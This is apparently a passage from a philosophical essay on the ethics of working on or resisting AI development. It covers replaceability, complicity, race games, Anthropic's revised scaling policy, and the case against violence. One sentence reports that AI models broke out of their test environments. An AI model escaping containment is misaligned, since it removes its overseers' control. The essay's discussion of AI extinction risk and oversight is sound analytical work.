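Sterri and Skjelbred argue that if AI replaced workers quickly, unions and other labor movements could force governments to ban further AI research. Job losses would be harder to dismiss as a glitch than an AI accident would. Workers might also see no point in retraining for jobs that AI would soon take as well. Small-business owners and others who feared for their livelihoods could join the push for a ban, even if they had never thought about extinction.

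The plan depends on rapid automation. If automation is gradual, people find new work, governments offer concessions, and those who lose their jobs may blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people worried about AI might, for now, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

This strategy is morally worse than it first appears. Sterri and Skjelbred defend it by pointing out that we usually let companies replace workers with machines, because almost everyone benefits in the long run. But a company that automates a factory wants cheaper goods, and would still get them if every worker found a better job the next day. An activist who opposes unemployment benefits so that workers will get angry needs them to suffer. The activist also can't appeal to the long-run benefits of automation while hoping to end it before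 they arrive.

The plan would also require secrecy. Sterri and Skjelbred recognize that workers won't trust people who helped put them out of work, so one group would have to speed up automation while another built the coalition against it. They leave open whether this could be done without becoming public. A movement that succeeded by deceiving its own members would also have trouble keeping their support for the decades a ban might need to last. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power and raise the risk of war. These effects would make an international treaty less likely.

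Cappelen and colleagues also raise practical doubts about a ban on AI. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, and labor unrest has usually delayed technologies rather than permanently banned them. A small exception is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline. Angry workers in the United States also have little influence over policy in China. Fast automation could make a ban harder still, because AI becomes harder to give up as an economy relies on it more.

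Timing may be the biggest problem. Sterri and Skjelbred expect mass automation to come before AI threatens human survival, because companies need profitable products to attract investment. METR's finding suggests a different order. AI can speed up research inside an AI company long before it replaces most workers elsewhere, and investors may fund that research because they expect it to make money later. If so, the most dangerous systems could arrive while most people still have their jobs.

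Unions could openly demand both protection for workers and limits on frontier training, without wanting anyone to lose a job first. Sterri and Skjelbred think such a movement would be weak until the threat to jobs was obvious. But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so campaigners have some public support and don't have to wait for things to get worse.

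## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

An engineer who thinks nobody can stop AI still has to decide whether to help build it. People who choose to help often defend themselves with a short argument:

1. Powerful AI will arrive just as soon, and be just as dangerous, whether or not I help.
2. If my help makes nothing worse, it isn't wrong.
3. So it isn't wrong for me to help.

The first premise relies on replaceability, the claim that if one person or company declines a task, another will do it with much the same result. Politicians use the same argument to defend selling weapons. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, saying in 2002 that if Britain shut down its defense industry, someone else would supply the arms.

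This premise claims much more than that AI is inevitable. Even if AI is inevitable, an engineer's work may still affect when it arrives and how dangerous it is.

### When the replacement isn't the same

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defense in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). One of his examples is a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that someone else will take if you turn it down. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of class notes on the paper, explains that Glover judges acts only by their consequences. He therefore accepts that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but he thinks people are too quick to believe that their own acts make no difference.

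Addressing a small part of a problem can still have a large effect. A donation to famine relief won't end the famine, but it may save someone's life. Similarly, suppose the leading AI company shut down and superintelligence arrived three months later as a result. If each year of safety research lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, as McAleese guesses, the delay would lower it by a quarter of a point. In a population of eight billion, that is 20 million lives saved in expectation. The shutdown could also do harm, because some people would die waiting for a cure and the risk of extinction could rise if the next company were much less careful. Those harms would also be effects of the company's decision, and the argument that someone else will build it anyway assumes that the decision has no effect.

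A single engineer matters far less than a company, but replacement is seldom complete even then. In a standard model of a job market, when one person withdraws, the number of people employed falls on average by

d / (s + d)

where s and d measure how strongly workers and employers respond to a change in pay. If both respond equally, employment falls by half a person. If few others have the skills, s is small and the gap stays mostly unfilled. An ordinary programmer is therefore much easier to replace than one of the few people who can improve the best AI models.

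Refusals can also influence other people. Glover describes "spirals", in which a small act sets off larger ones, as when a political party's loss of votes leads it to lose more. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Four days after Coxon posted, Amodei called for a slowdown, and the leaders of three rival companies endorsed his call within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

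A replacement could continue Coxon's research but could not have resigned in his place. Still, he may not deserve all the credit, because *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) had already quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. Most people who resign also get far less attention than he did.

These points all concern results, so consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can use them. If a particular engineer's choice would not change the outcome, someone who objects to the work needs a different argument.

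### Harm that nobody does alone

In a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on mistakes in moral mathematics, Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that were a good excuse, neither would have done anything wrong, although together they murdered him. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

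Suppose only five companies can build superintelligence, and any four would do it just as fast as all five. Each can say its own work changes nothing, but if all five stopped, nobody would build it.

Glover answered such cases by dividing up the harm. He imagines 100 bandits who raid a village, each of whom eats one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice losing one bean, but they all go hungry as before, so Glover holds each bandit responsible for the equivalent of one lunch. In Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a student doubts that this proves enough, because one person's share of something like air pollution may be tiny. The shares could be much larger with AI. If 10,000 researchers share equally in a 10% risk of killing eight billion people, each one's share is 80,000 expected deaths.

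But Parfit showed that crediting each person with an equal share of what a group achieves can mislead when people are replaceable. In his example, four rescuers can save 100 trapped miners. One of the four could instead save ten other people elsewhere, and a fifth person is ready to take her place. Her share of the miners is 25 people, so by that measure she should stay. But if she leaves, all 110 people live. If shares exaggerate what a replaceable rescuer achieves, they also exaggerate what a replaceable researcher would prevent by quitting. Parfit's own principle avoids this problem because it is based on what the whole group does.

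A consequentialist who looks only at the effects of each act can't use that principle. It suits rule consequentialists, who ask which rules would work best if people generally followed them, and Kantians, who ask whether everyone could act on the same policy. Glover doubts such tests because people can describe the same act in many ways. An engineer might describe the same work as "building superintelligence" or "building a safer version of what others are about to build". The second description sounds better, but if all five companies act on it, each gives the others their reason to continue.

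Parfit's principle is limited too, because it applies only to a group that could prevent the harm by acting together. If a sixth company abroad would go ahead whether or not the five stopped, the five aren't such a group.

### How a prediction of a race can cause one

Whether companies stop together depends partly on what they expect of one another. Suppose that two companies must each decide whether to race or hold back, and that higher numbers are better:

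| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 4 each | Company gets 1, rival gets 3 |
| **Company races** | Company gets 3, rival gets 1 | 2 each |

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. On average, the company gets

holding back: 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q

racing: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Holding back is better if 1 + 3q > 2 + q, which means that q, the chance that the other company holds back, is above 1/2. If each company thinks the other is 60% likely to hold back, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.6, so both hold back and get 4. Suppose a prominent person then declares the race inevitable, and each company's estimate drops to 40%. Racing is now worth 2.4 and holding back 2.2, so both race and get 2. The forecast will seem to have been right all along, although it caused a race that neither company wanted.

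The opposite forecast, that companies will slow down, can also be self-fulfilling. A public call to slow down may lead each company to expect restraint from the others, especially if their leaders quickly agree, as they did in September.

If the lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q, which is always one point more than holding back. Both companies therefore race whatever they believe about each other, and each ends up with 2 when it could have had 4. Claiming that the race is inevitable does no harm in this case, because the claim is correct unless somebody changes the payoffs. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make holding back the better choice for both.

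Which of these games AI companies are playing depends on what a lone racer can expect to win. An executive who expects to control superintelligence may value winning at 5, while one who expects to lose control of it should value winning far less. Chief executives who ask for rules that bind everyone could be in either game. They might need only reassurance about their rivals, or they might intend to race until a government stops them. If a lone racer gets 5, a company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still lose by holding back first. This weakens the argument of the former Trump official David Sacks, who, according to Berkowitz, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government and said that otherwise their appeals were probably an attempt to get favorable regulation.

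More rivals make restraint harder, even when each company would prefer to hold back if all the others did. If a company has five rivals who decide independently, each must be more than 87% likely to hold back for the chance that all five do to exceed one half, because 0.87⁵ is about one half. Amodei has said that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, which means there is at least one more rival that no American agreement would bind.

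### Taking part in a wrong

Some philosophers think it can be wrong to take part in something even when refusing would change nothing, or would make matters worse. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973. George, a chemist with small children, badly needs work. A colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more enthusiastically.

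A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams objected that this treats George as a mere channel for results and ignores what Williams called integrity: George is specially responsible for what he himself does, and his convictions are part of who he is.

The objection is less convincing when the stakes are high. If the other man's enthusiasm led to a weapon that killed a thousand more people, George's integrity would do little to console their families. Williams accepted that consequences sometimes outweigh integrity. In his companion example, a captain is about to shoot 20 villagers and offers to spare 19 if a visitor named Jim shoots one, and Williams thought that Jim should probably do it.

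Butterflies and Wheels gives a simpler case. A group of young men come across an old man, and one of them is determined to rob him. If another member of the group robs the old man first, that robber can't escape blame by saying that the robbery was going to happen anyway. The essay is correct that most people would blame him. It also claims that consequentialists must agree, which goes too far, since they compare an act with what would have happened otherwise.

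Christopher Kutz developed a theory of this kind of blame in *Complicity* (2000). One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would still have burned with one bomber fewer. Kutz holds that each airman is accountable for the destruction, however little difference he made, because he intentionally did his part in a joint project to cause it.

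This fits colleagues within an AI company better than it fits rival companies. Engineers at Anthropic work together on the same models, while Anthropic and OpenAI compete. The engineers also don't intend a catastrophe, whereas the airmen were trying to destroy the city. Under Kutz's principle, the engineers can be accountable for what their company does, but somebody still has to show that building the AI is wrong. People who think nobody may impose a risk of extinction on others without their agreement will say it is wrong, but those who consider the gamble reasonable will disagree and so won't see the engineers as complicit in a wrong.

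These arguments rest on the view that some acts are wrong in themselves, or that morality is partly about character, so consequentialists can use them only indirectly. Glover discusses the possibility that people who believed harmless participation was permissible would use that belief to excuse terrible things. A consequentialist might therefore want the public to reject the excuse, even though it is sometimes sound.

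The case for taking part is stronger if doing so would lower the danger. If a careless surgeon is about to perform a risky operation on an unconscious patient and nobody can prevent it, a better surgeon may take over, because that is best for the patient. A hired killer can't defend himself in the same way by pointing out that his rival is a better shot. The surgeon is trying to protect the person at risk, and AI companies that consider themselves careful say they are doing the same.

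### A careful developer at the front

Anthropic thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the front. The company calls this position a "calculated bet", in a passage quoted by the online commenter kouteiheika. It doesn't claim that its own work makes no difference. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on the builders' choices, such as how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe.

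The claim that Anthropic is replaceable, because someone else would build AI anyway, can't be combined with the claim that Anthropic should be at the front. Anthropic has a special reason to be there only if it matters who builds AI, and in that case it is responsible for everything its presence changes, including how fast its rivals move.

Suppose that without the careful company, a rival would build superintelligence with a 20% risk of catastrophe. The careful company has an even chance of getting there first, with a system that carries a 15% risk. But the added competition makes both of them hurry, which raises each risk by c percentage points. The total risk, in percent, is then

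½(15 + c) + ½(20 + c) = 17.5 + c

The careful company makes the world safer only if c is below 2.5. Nobody knows what c is, and the evidence points both ways.

Anthropic's rivals do sometimes copy its precautions, which supports the company's case. Anthropic (2026) says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within a few months of its first one in 2023. In September 2026, Anthropic unilaterally promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

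One objection comes from Coxon, who said after three years of research at the two companies that they cared more about beating each other than about safety. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose dangers Amodei describes. This weakens Anthropic's case, because the leader can't claim as plausibly as a company in fourth place that the others would go just as fast without it. The others are trying to catch up with the leader, and METR found that Anthropic's own progress had roughly doubled in speed.

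### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

A careful developer lowers the risk only if it is willing to act differently from its rivals when it matters. For over two years, Anthropic's main evidence of that willingness was its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards once a model had certain dangerous abilities. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say the policy included a commitment to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with a new version of the policy. The new version separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also sets nonbinding public safety goals and requires a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

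Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, its tests were too ambiguous to provide the evidence it had hoped would persuade governments and rivals to act when a model crossed a danger threshold. Its models knew enough biology to pass most quick tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Second, the US government had become less interested in safety rules. Third, one company may be unable to provide some of the safeguards that later thresholds would require, such as protecting a model from the most capable government hackers.

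Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defends it more bluntly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks it is a mistake to get responsible companies to slow down alone when others won't. Meeting the old requirements might have meant pausing for years, and he expected the world to see a lone pause as a false alarm. He doesn't regard the race as mainly a coordination problem, so he would presumably reject the version of the two-company game in which mutual trust is enough. He objects to promising a lone pause in advance, but he allows that pausing alone to sound the alarm could one day be the best option.

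In the online discussion of Karnofsky's post, one critic said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that he should hold it to account. Another said that people had relied on the pledge when choosing careers. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of this, and that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

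A company can be right that pausing alone would achieve little and still have wronged people who relied on its word. The broken promise, if it was one, also affects what others expect. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic's own evidence gives this worry some support, because if rivals copied the policy, they may also copy Anthropic's retreat from it.

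Another critic complained that Anthropic treated politics as something that happens to it. If competition was forcing the company to give up safeguards, the critic argued, its leaders should have been loudly telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Seven months later, Amodei called for a slower pace, and his rivals agreed within hours. By then, AI progress had sped up, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported models breaking out of their test environments. Even with these changes, the response suggests that Anthropic had more influence over its rivals than it had assumed in February.

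The early proposals for such policies dealt better with the problem of reckless rivals. Karnofsky, who developed the idea with METR, quotes a 2023 METR text that would let a company continue past its limits if other companies' work was too dangerous and it had exhausted its other options. But the company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. He now thinks this language was too strong, given how unclear the evidence can be. Yet without some such admission, a company can say "others are doing it" indefinitely, and outsiders cannot tell when it has stopped believing that its work is safe.

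### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that the company is "not a safe AI company". The signatories included Pinker, Soares, the accelerationist Beff Jezos, and several moral philosophers, including Kutz. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that over 1,000 people signed within a week and that the share sale raised more than $81 billion.

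According to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center for AI Safety charged that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropped its commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said the signatories disagree about almost everything else but are all alarmed by a company that equates its own dominance with the good of everyone.

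A company can warn of a danger while building it without being hypocritical. If Anthropic is right that others would build AI less carefully, the warning is a reason for it to compete, and competing takes a lot of money. The statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles Anthropic out for using its reputation for safety to win investors, employees and political influence. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a race to the top is supposed to work this way, since companies will compete on safety only if they benefit from it.

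But the defense works only if the company deserves its reputation, and investors make that reputation harder to keep. People who bought shares because they expect self-improving AI will lose money if the company holds it back. Hendrycks's complaint also points to a real weakness in the reasoning, which is that nearly every developer can believe it is more careful than the others. If they all enter the race for that reason, most of them are mistaken, and together they have sped it up.

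The charge about lobbying could be the most serious. Anyone who builds AI only because others would build it anyway should want those others to agree to stop, since the excuse no longer holds once they do. Amodei says that Anthropic has long argued for well-considered regulation, even when people accused it of trying to shape the rules in its own favor. A company can hold that position and still oppose a badly written bill. But if Anthropic has worked to weaken rules that would have restrained everyone, it has helped preserve the competition it uses to justify building AI.

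## Whether there is a duty to resist when success is unlikely

Most people will never work for an AI company, so they don't have to decide whether to quit one. They could still vote on the issue, campaign, give money or protest. Many people who think AI might kill everyone do none of these things, often because they expect to fail.

### The idle argument

One ancient argument for doing nothing starts from fate. Cicero, in *de Fato* (44 BC), applies it to a sick man. If fate has decided whether he will recover, calling a doctor won't change the outcome, so there is no point in calling one. Philosophers named this the idle argument, because anyone who followed it would never do anything.

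The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument because some events can happen only through others. It may be fated that Laius will father Oedipus, but not that he will do so whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Likewise, Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. If the patient is going to recover, that may be because he will call the doctor.

The reply also holds if nothing is fated. Suppose that 90 out of 100 patients recover if they call a doctor and 40 out of 100 recover if they don't. Each patient will either recover or not, but calling the doctor still leads to 50 more recoveries.

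People can make the same mistake about AI by reasoning that protests won't help if AI is going to kill us and are unnecessary if it isn't. But if governments ever sign a treaty to limit AI, it will probably be because people campaigned for one, and if AI turns out to be safe, that may be because people worked to make it so.

Chrysippus showed only that an outcome can depend on what people do, not that any particular outcome does. The sun, for example, will burn out whatever we do. Resisting AI is futile only if the result would be the same whatever people might realistically try, and that is much harder to show than that AI will arrive someday. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one later version of the idle argument as a real problem for the Stoics. But the Stoics thought that fate settled everything, including whether the patient would call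 the doctor, and people who call AI inevitable seldom believe anything so strong.

### What impossibility excuses

Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", meaning that a person has a duty to do something only if they can do it. Nobody has a duty to stop an earthquake, for example. Likewise, if AI were certain to kill everyone whatever anyone did, nobody would have a duty to prevent it.

People can have a duty to attempt something that is possible but unlikely to succeed. A lifeguard with a 10% chance of reaching a drowning child in time should still swim out. Because the odds are poor, she may not have to enter a current that would probably drown her too, but she should be willing to get cold and exhausted. The duty weakens gradually as the chance of success falls, and it disappears if success is impossible. People who call resistance hopeless often mean that it will probably fail,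 but they excuse themselves as if it were impossible.

Even if nobody can prevent superintelligence, campaigners might delay it, or secure rules that leave people with more control over their lives once it exists. Almost anyone can refuse to help build it, since refusing doesn't require anyone else's cooperation.

The principle is harder to apply to groups. No ordinary citizen can bring about a treaty alone, so each can truthfully say "I can't stop this", although a hundred million of them might stop it together. Each of them can still join in. If hardly anyone else is willing, a person may not have to do much more than say publicly that they would join if others did, which is still worth doing because other people may be waiting to hear it.

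### What one more campaigner adds

Imagine a campaign of one million people that has a 1% chance of succeeding. Success would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

0.01 × 0.10 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

This is eight lives for each member, but it doesn't follow that a newcomer will save eight people by joining. As Parfit's example of the trapped miners showed, a person's share of a total can be very different from what she adds to it. A newcomer's contribution depends on how much one more member raises the campaign's chance of success.

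If the chance of success is proportional to the number of members raised to some power *a*, one more member adds about *a* × 8 lives:

| How the chance of success grows | *a* | Expected lives added by one more member |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't, because the campaign already has all the people it can use | 0 | 0 |
| With the square root of membership | 0.5 | 4 |
| In proportion to membership | 1 | 8 |
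| With the square of membership, because members make one another more effective | 2 | 16 |

The third row could be realistic. Suppose governments will act once enough people have joined, but nobody knows how many that is, and any number up to 100 million is equally likely. A million members then have a 1% chance of being enough, and the next person to join has a one-in-100-million chance of being the one who makes governments act. But if everyone knew that it would take ten million members, and only a million would ever join, one more would not improve the chance of success. A member who makes the cause look foolish could harm it.

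For small efforts, the exact figure may not matter much. If a newcomer adds only a thousandth of the average, that is still 0.008 lives, or nearly four months of one person's life, since people have about 40 years left on average. This is a good return on a few evenings of work, though a poor one on years of it.

### Small chances of vast outcomes

Even in the third row, the chance that one member makes the difference between survival and extinction is only one in a billion. Ignoring such a small chance seems sensible, and the 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything less likely than one in 10,000 as impossible. But people who followed his rule would hardly ever vote in national elections, since one well-known estimate puts the average chance that a single vote decides an American presidential election at about one in 60 million.

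Buffon's rule of ignoring chances below one in 10,000 makes more sense if people apply it to the whole campaign rather than to each member. The campaign has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing extinction, which is ten times Buffon's limit. If each of its million members considered only their own chance of making the difference, they could together give up an opportunity to save eight million lives in expectation.

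Multiplying small chances by large numbers can also go badly wrong. If the future might contain 10²³ lives, then on the impersonal view even a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of saving it would be worth 100 million lives. Someone who reasoned this way would have to abandon their other plans to help any stranger who claimed that enough lives were at stake. Philosophers disagree about how to avoid this conclusion, but in practice it helps to ask what evidence supports the estimate. People can roughly judge a mass campaign's odds of success from what earlier campaigns achieved. But nobody has evidence to distinguish a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of saving the future from an equally small chance of ruining it. A case for resisting AI should therefore use probabilities that somebody can defend with evidence.

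### Fighting without hope of winning

Many philosophers accept the success condition, under which a victim may harm an attacker only if doing so has a reasonable chance of averting the threat. In war, the condition is supposed to keep leaders from wasting lives in fights they can't win. *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth, 2022) discusses the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising of April 1943, when Jews took up arms against the Germans who were deporting them to the Treblinka death camp. The fighters knew that they would almost certainly die. The success condition therefore seems to imply that they had no right to kill German soldiers in self-defense, which is very hard to believe.

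The philosopher Daniel Statman tries to keep the condition by changing what counts as success. He argues that the fighters were defending their honor. One of their leaders said they were fighting for "three lines in history". In Statman's view, they succeeded regardless of how the battle ended, because by resisting they showed that they were not objects for others to dispose of.

Hereth objects that Statman's view faces a problem whether or not victims lose their honor by not fighting. If they do, then the people who went to Treblinka without a fight lost theirs, which is a repugnant thing to say. If they don't, then they didn't need to kill anyone to protect it, and self-defense permits only necessary harm. Joseph Bowen, another critic, points out that people might be able to affirm their honor in less harmful ways. Several rabbis were among the critics of the uprising itself, and *Moral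 considerations relating to criticism of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* reviews their moral objections. Perhaps the simplest solution is to drop the success condition for attackers as guilty as the Nazis, since it is hard to see why victims should be forbidden to harm mass murderers just because resistance is unlikely to succeed.

The success condition restricts harm to other people, so peaceful resistance, such as marching or writing to a legislator, is permissible even when it is unlikely to succeed. The Warsaw fighters had a right to fight, and most people admire them for it, but their case doesn't show that anyone has a duty to resist. If Hereth is correct, those who didn't fight had nothing to be ashamed of, and the same should be true of a person who believes that AI will kill her and spends her remaining time with her family.

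### A duty to resist injustice

In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), the philosopher Candice Delmas argues that people have a duty, not just a right, to resist serious injustice, sometimes by breaking the law. She bases this duty on the usual reasons for obeying the law: a natural duty of justice, fairness, the duty of a Good Samaritan to help people in danger, and what members of a community owe one another. Thoreau, Gandhi and King also tended to describe disobedience as a duty, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

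The Samaritan duty fits AI best of these reasons, because it doesn't require a wrongdoer. People in a burning house need help whether or not somebody lit the fire on purpose. The duty of justice applies only if the race to build AI is unjust, as it may be if companies are risking people's lives without their consent. Fairness could also give a reason to resist, since a treaty would protect everybody, and people who never campaigned for it would be relying on those who did.

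Delmas's critics mostly object to how far her argument goes. *Getting the duty to resist right* (2023) finds a problem in deriving a duty to disobey from the same principles that support obedience. Another review of *A Duty to Resist*, published by Rutgers, says it would be surprising if John Rawls's duty to obey the law sometimes required people to riot or even commit terrorism, as Delmas's argument suggests. These objections matter less to someone who only wants to know whether they should join a lawful campaign.

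AI differs from the injustices in this literature in two important ways. First, there may be no aggressor. The Germans in Warsaw intended to kill the people they deported, but most AI engineers hope to help people, and the system that might kill us doesn't exist yet. Second, informed people disagree about the facts. By April 1943 the fighters in the ghetto knew that deportation meant death, whereas estimates of the risk from AI range from almost zero to near certainty. If the pessimists are wrong, stopping AI would hurt innocent patients whom AI could have cured.

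It is therefore hard to defend a duty to resist AI that applies to everyone regardless of what they believe. A more plausible duty is to investigate the risk and act on what one concludes. Someone who concludes that the risk is negligible has no reason to resist, but someone who puts it at 50% and thinks campaigning might reduce it would need a good excuse for doing nothing. Disagreement among experts isn't enough of an excuse by itself. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was safe and their median estimate was a 5% chance of collapse, the people living under it would have good reason to object.

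### Dignity and hope

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced a strategy he called "Death with Dignity". He left readers free to treat it as a joke, but he argued for it at length. He thought humanity's chance of surviving AI was close to zero, which made it hard for people to keep working. He suggested that they aim to improve the odds, however slightly, rather than to survive. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes this as one of three ways out of despair. People can change their psychology, which is difficult. They can decide that success is likely after all, which may mean fooling themselves. Or, as Yudkowsky proposed, they can change their goal to one they can achieve.

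Yudkowsky measures dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If p is the chance that humanity survives, the number to increase is

log₂(p / (1 − p))

Each doubling of the odds of survival adds one point of dignity. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore earns about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. This scoring may motivate people, because their work still counts when the situation is desperate. But it is a poor measure of what the work achieves. In a world of eight billion people, the first improvement saves eight million lives on average, and the second saves 1.3 billion.

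Taken literally, the measure can also rank the wrong project higher. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%. One project is certain to raise it to 0.2%. Another has a 10% chance of raising it to 5% and otherwise does nothing. Someone who wants humanity to survive should choose the second project, because it raises the overall chance to about 0.6%, but it earns only 0.57 points of dignity on average, compared with one point for the first.

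Yudkowsky would probably distrust the 10%. He warned that desperate people overrate clever schemes, and that in a field this difficult, a plan that seems to have a decent chance usually has almost none. He also warned against making a false assumption because everyone is doomed unless it is true. A person who makes one such assumption tends to make more. If a plan depends on three independent assumptions that each have a 10% chance of being true, it has at most a 0.1% chance of working.

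*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts much of his outlook but calls the talk of dying depressing and suggests a different attitude. In card games, an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win. If only an ace can save her, she should play as though the next card will be an ace, because she loses anyway if it isn't. This is good advice for a player with nothing else to lose, but it is more dangerous for a movement, which can lose its money, allies and reputation for honesty if the gamble fails. The two attitudes are compatible as long as people playing for an unlikely win remember how unlikely it is.

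Philosophers have usually thought that hoping for something requires only wanting it and believing it is possible. Someone can therefore hope that a treaty will succeed while expecting it to fail, without holding any false beliefs. Such hope also makes people more likely to notice an opportunity, as Yudkowsky wanted them to. His own institute, for example, worked for years on the technical problem of alignment, then turned toward policy and public outreach when that looked hopeless. One reader who welcomed the change commented on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that if researchers can't speed up work on alignment, they have to slow down work on making AI more capable.

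### The case for calm resignation

Constant dread makes people miserable and seldom makes them more effective. A person who can do little about AI might reasonably accept that she can't control the outcome and get on with her life. She will have spent her last years well if the pessimists are right, and avoided decades of needless fear if they are wrong. Few people would criticize a patient with an incurable illness for taking a vacation instead of reading medical journals.

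The Stoics, whose leaders included Chrysippus, recommended this sort of calm. They saw no conflict between accepting one's fate and calling the doctor. Elsewhere, Cicero reports their comparison with an archer, who does everything he can to aim well and is content with that even if he misses. On this view, resignation concerns how a person feels about the result and leaves open how hard she should try, so she can campaign for a pause and stay calm about whether it happens.

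Resignation is harder to justify when people use it as a reason to do nothing or urge it on others. A campaign to slow AI loses at most one member when someone privately gives up, but if she persuades a thousand others that the campaign is hopeless, she may help to make it so. A senator or the head of an AI company also has less excuse for giving up than a retired teacher, because they can do more about the risk.

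### How much anyone has to do

The Samaritan duty is usually limited to help that a person can give without unreasonable sacrifice. If the stakes alone determined a person's duties, anyone who took AI risk seriously might have to give up everything else, and few people believe morality is so demanding, even when lives are at stake. One way to set the limit is to ask what each person would have to do if everyone did a fair share. If 100 million people each spent two hours a year on a campaign, they would do as much work as 100,000 full-time employees. Most people do nothing, and philosophers disagree about whether the rest must then do more. But it is hard to excuse someone who shares the worry and won't give even two hours a year.

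Pho (2026) reports in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that Elliot Callender, 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco on December 2, 2026. Pho sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. This gap doesn't show that the advocates are insincere, because people can believe a danger is urgent and still think drastic measures won't help.

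A hunger strike mainly endangers the striker, so the rules about harming others don't forbid it. But nobody has a duty to starve for a small chance of changing a company's decision, and friends who share the striker's aims may reasonably try to talk him out of it. Someone considering such a sacrifice should ask people who understand campaigns whether it is likely to work, because people in despair judge this poorly.

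### Why violence fails every test

On April 10, 2026, somebody attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco with a firebomb. Nobody was hurt. The police arrested a 20-year-old man, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He is also accused of trying to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters and threatening to burn the building down.

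Even for someone convinced that AI will kill everyone, the ethics of self-defense permits harm only when a less harmful alternative wouldn't work. Opponents of AI can campaign, sue, strike and vote, and most Americans already agree with them that AI is developing too fast. Self-defense also requires a reasonable chance of success, which an attack on an executive would not have, because OpenAI would appoint someone else and its rivals would carry on. Killing a developer would likewise achieve nothing if nearly all of them are replaceable, as people in the industry often say.

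Proportionality is a separate requirement. *Proportionality and the Psychotic Aggressor* describes it as a limit on what society will sacrifice to protect a legitimate interest from attack. The interests protected and sacrificed don't have to be equal, but they must be reasonably related. Comparing one life with eight billion would matter only if taking that life would save the eight billion, and it wouldn't. The victims would also include people who intend no harm and who may sincerely think their work will save lives.

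Violence would probably make extinction more likely, because it would make peaceful campaigners look dangerous and give companies a reason to become more secretive. If one attack cut the million-person campaign's chance of success from 1% to 0.9%, it would cause 800,000 more deaths on average. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that no extreme and unethical act would save the world, so a person who cares about results has no reason to commit one. Anyone who thinks they have found an exception has reason to doubt it, because many people have been sure that murder would save the world and were wrong.

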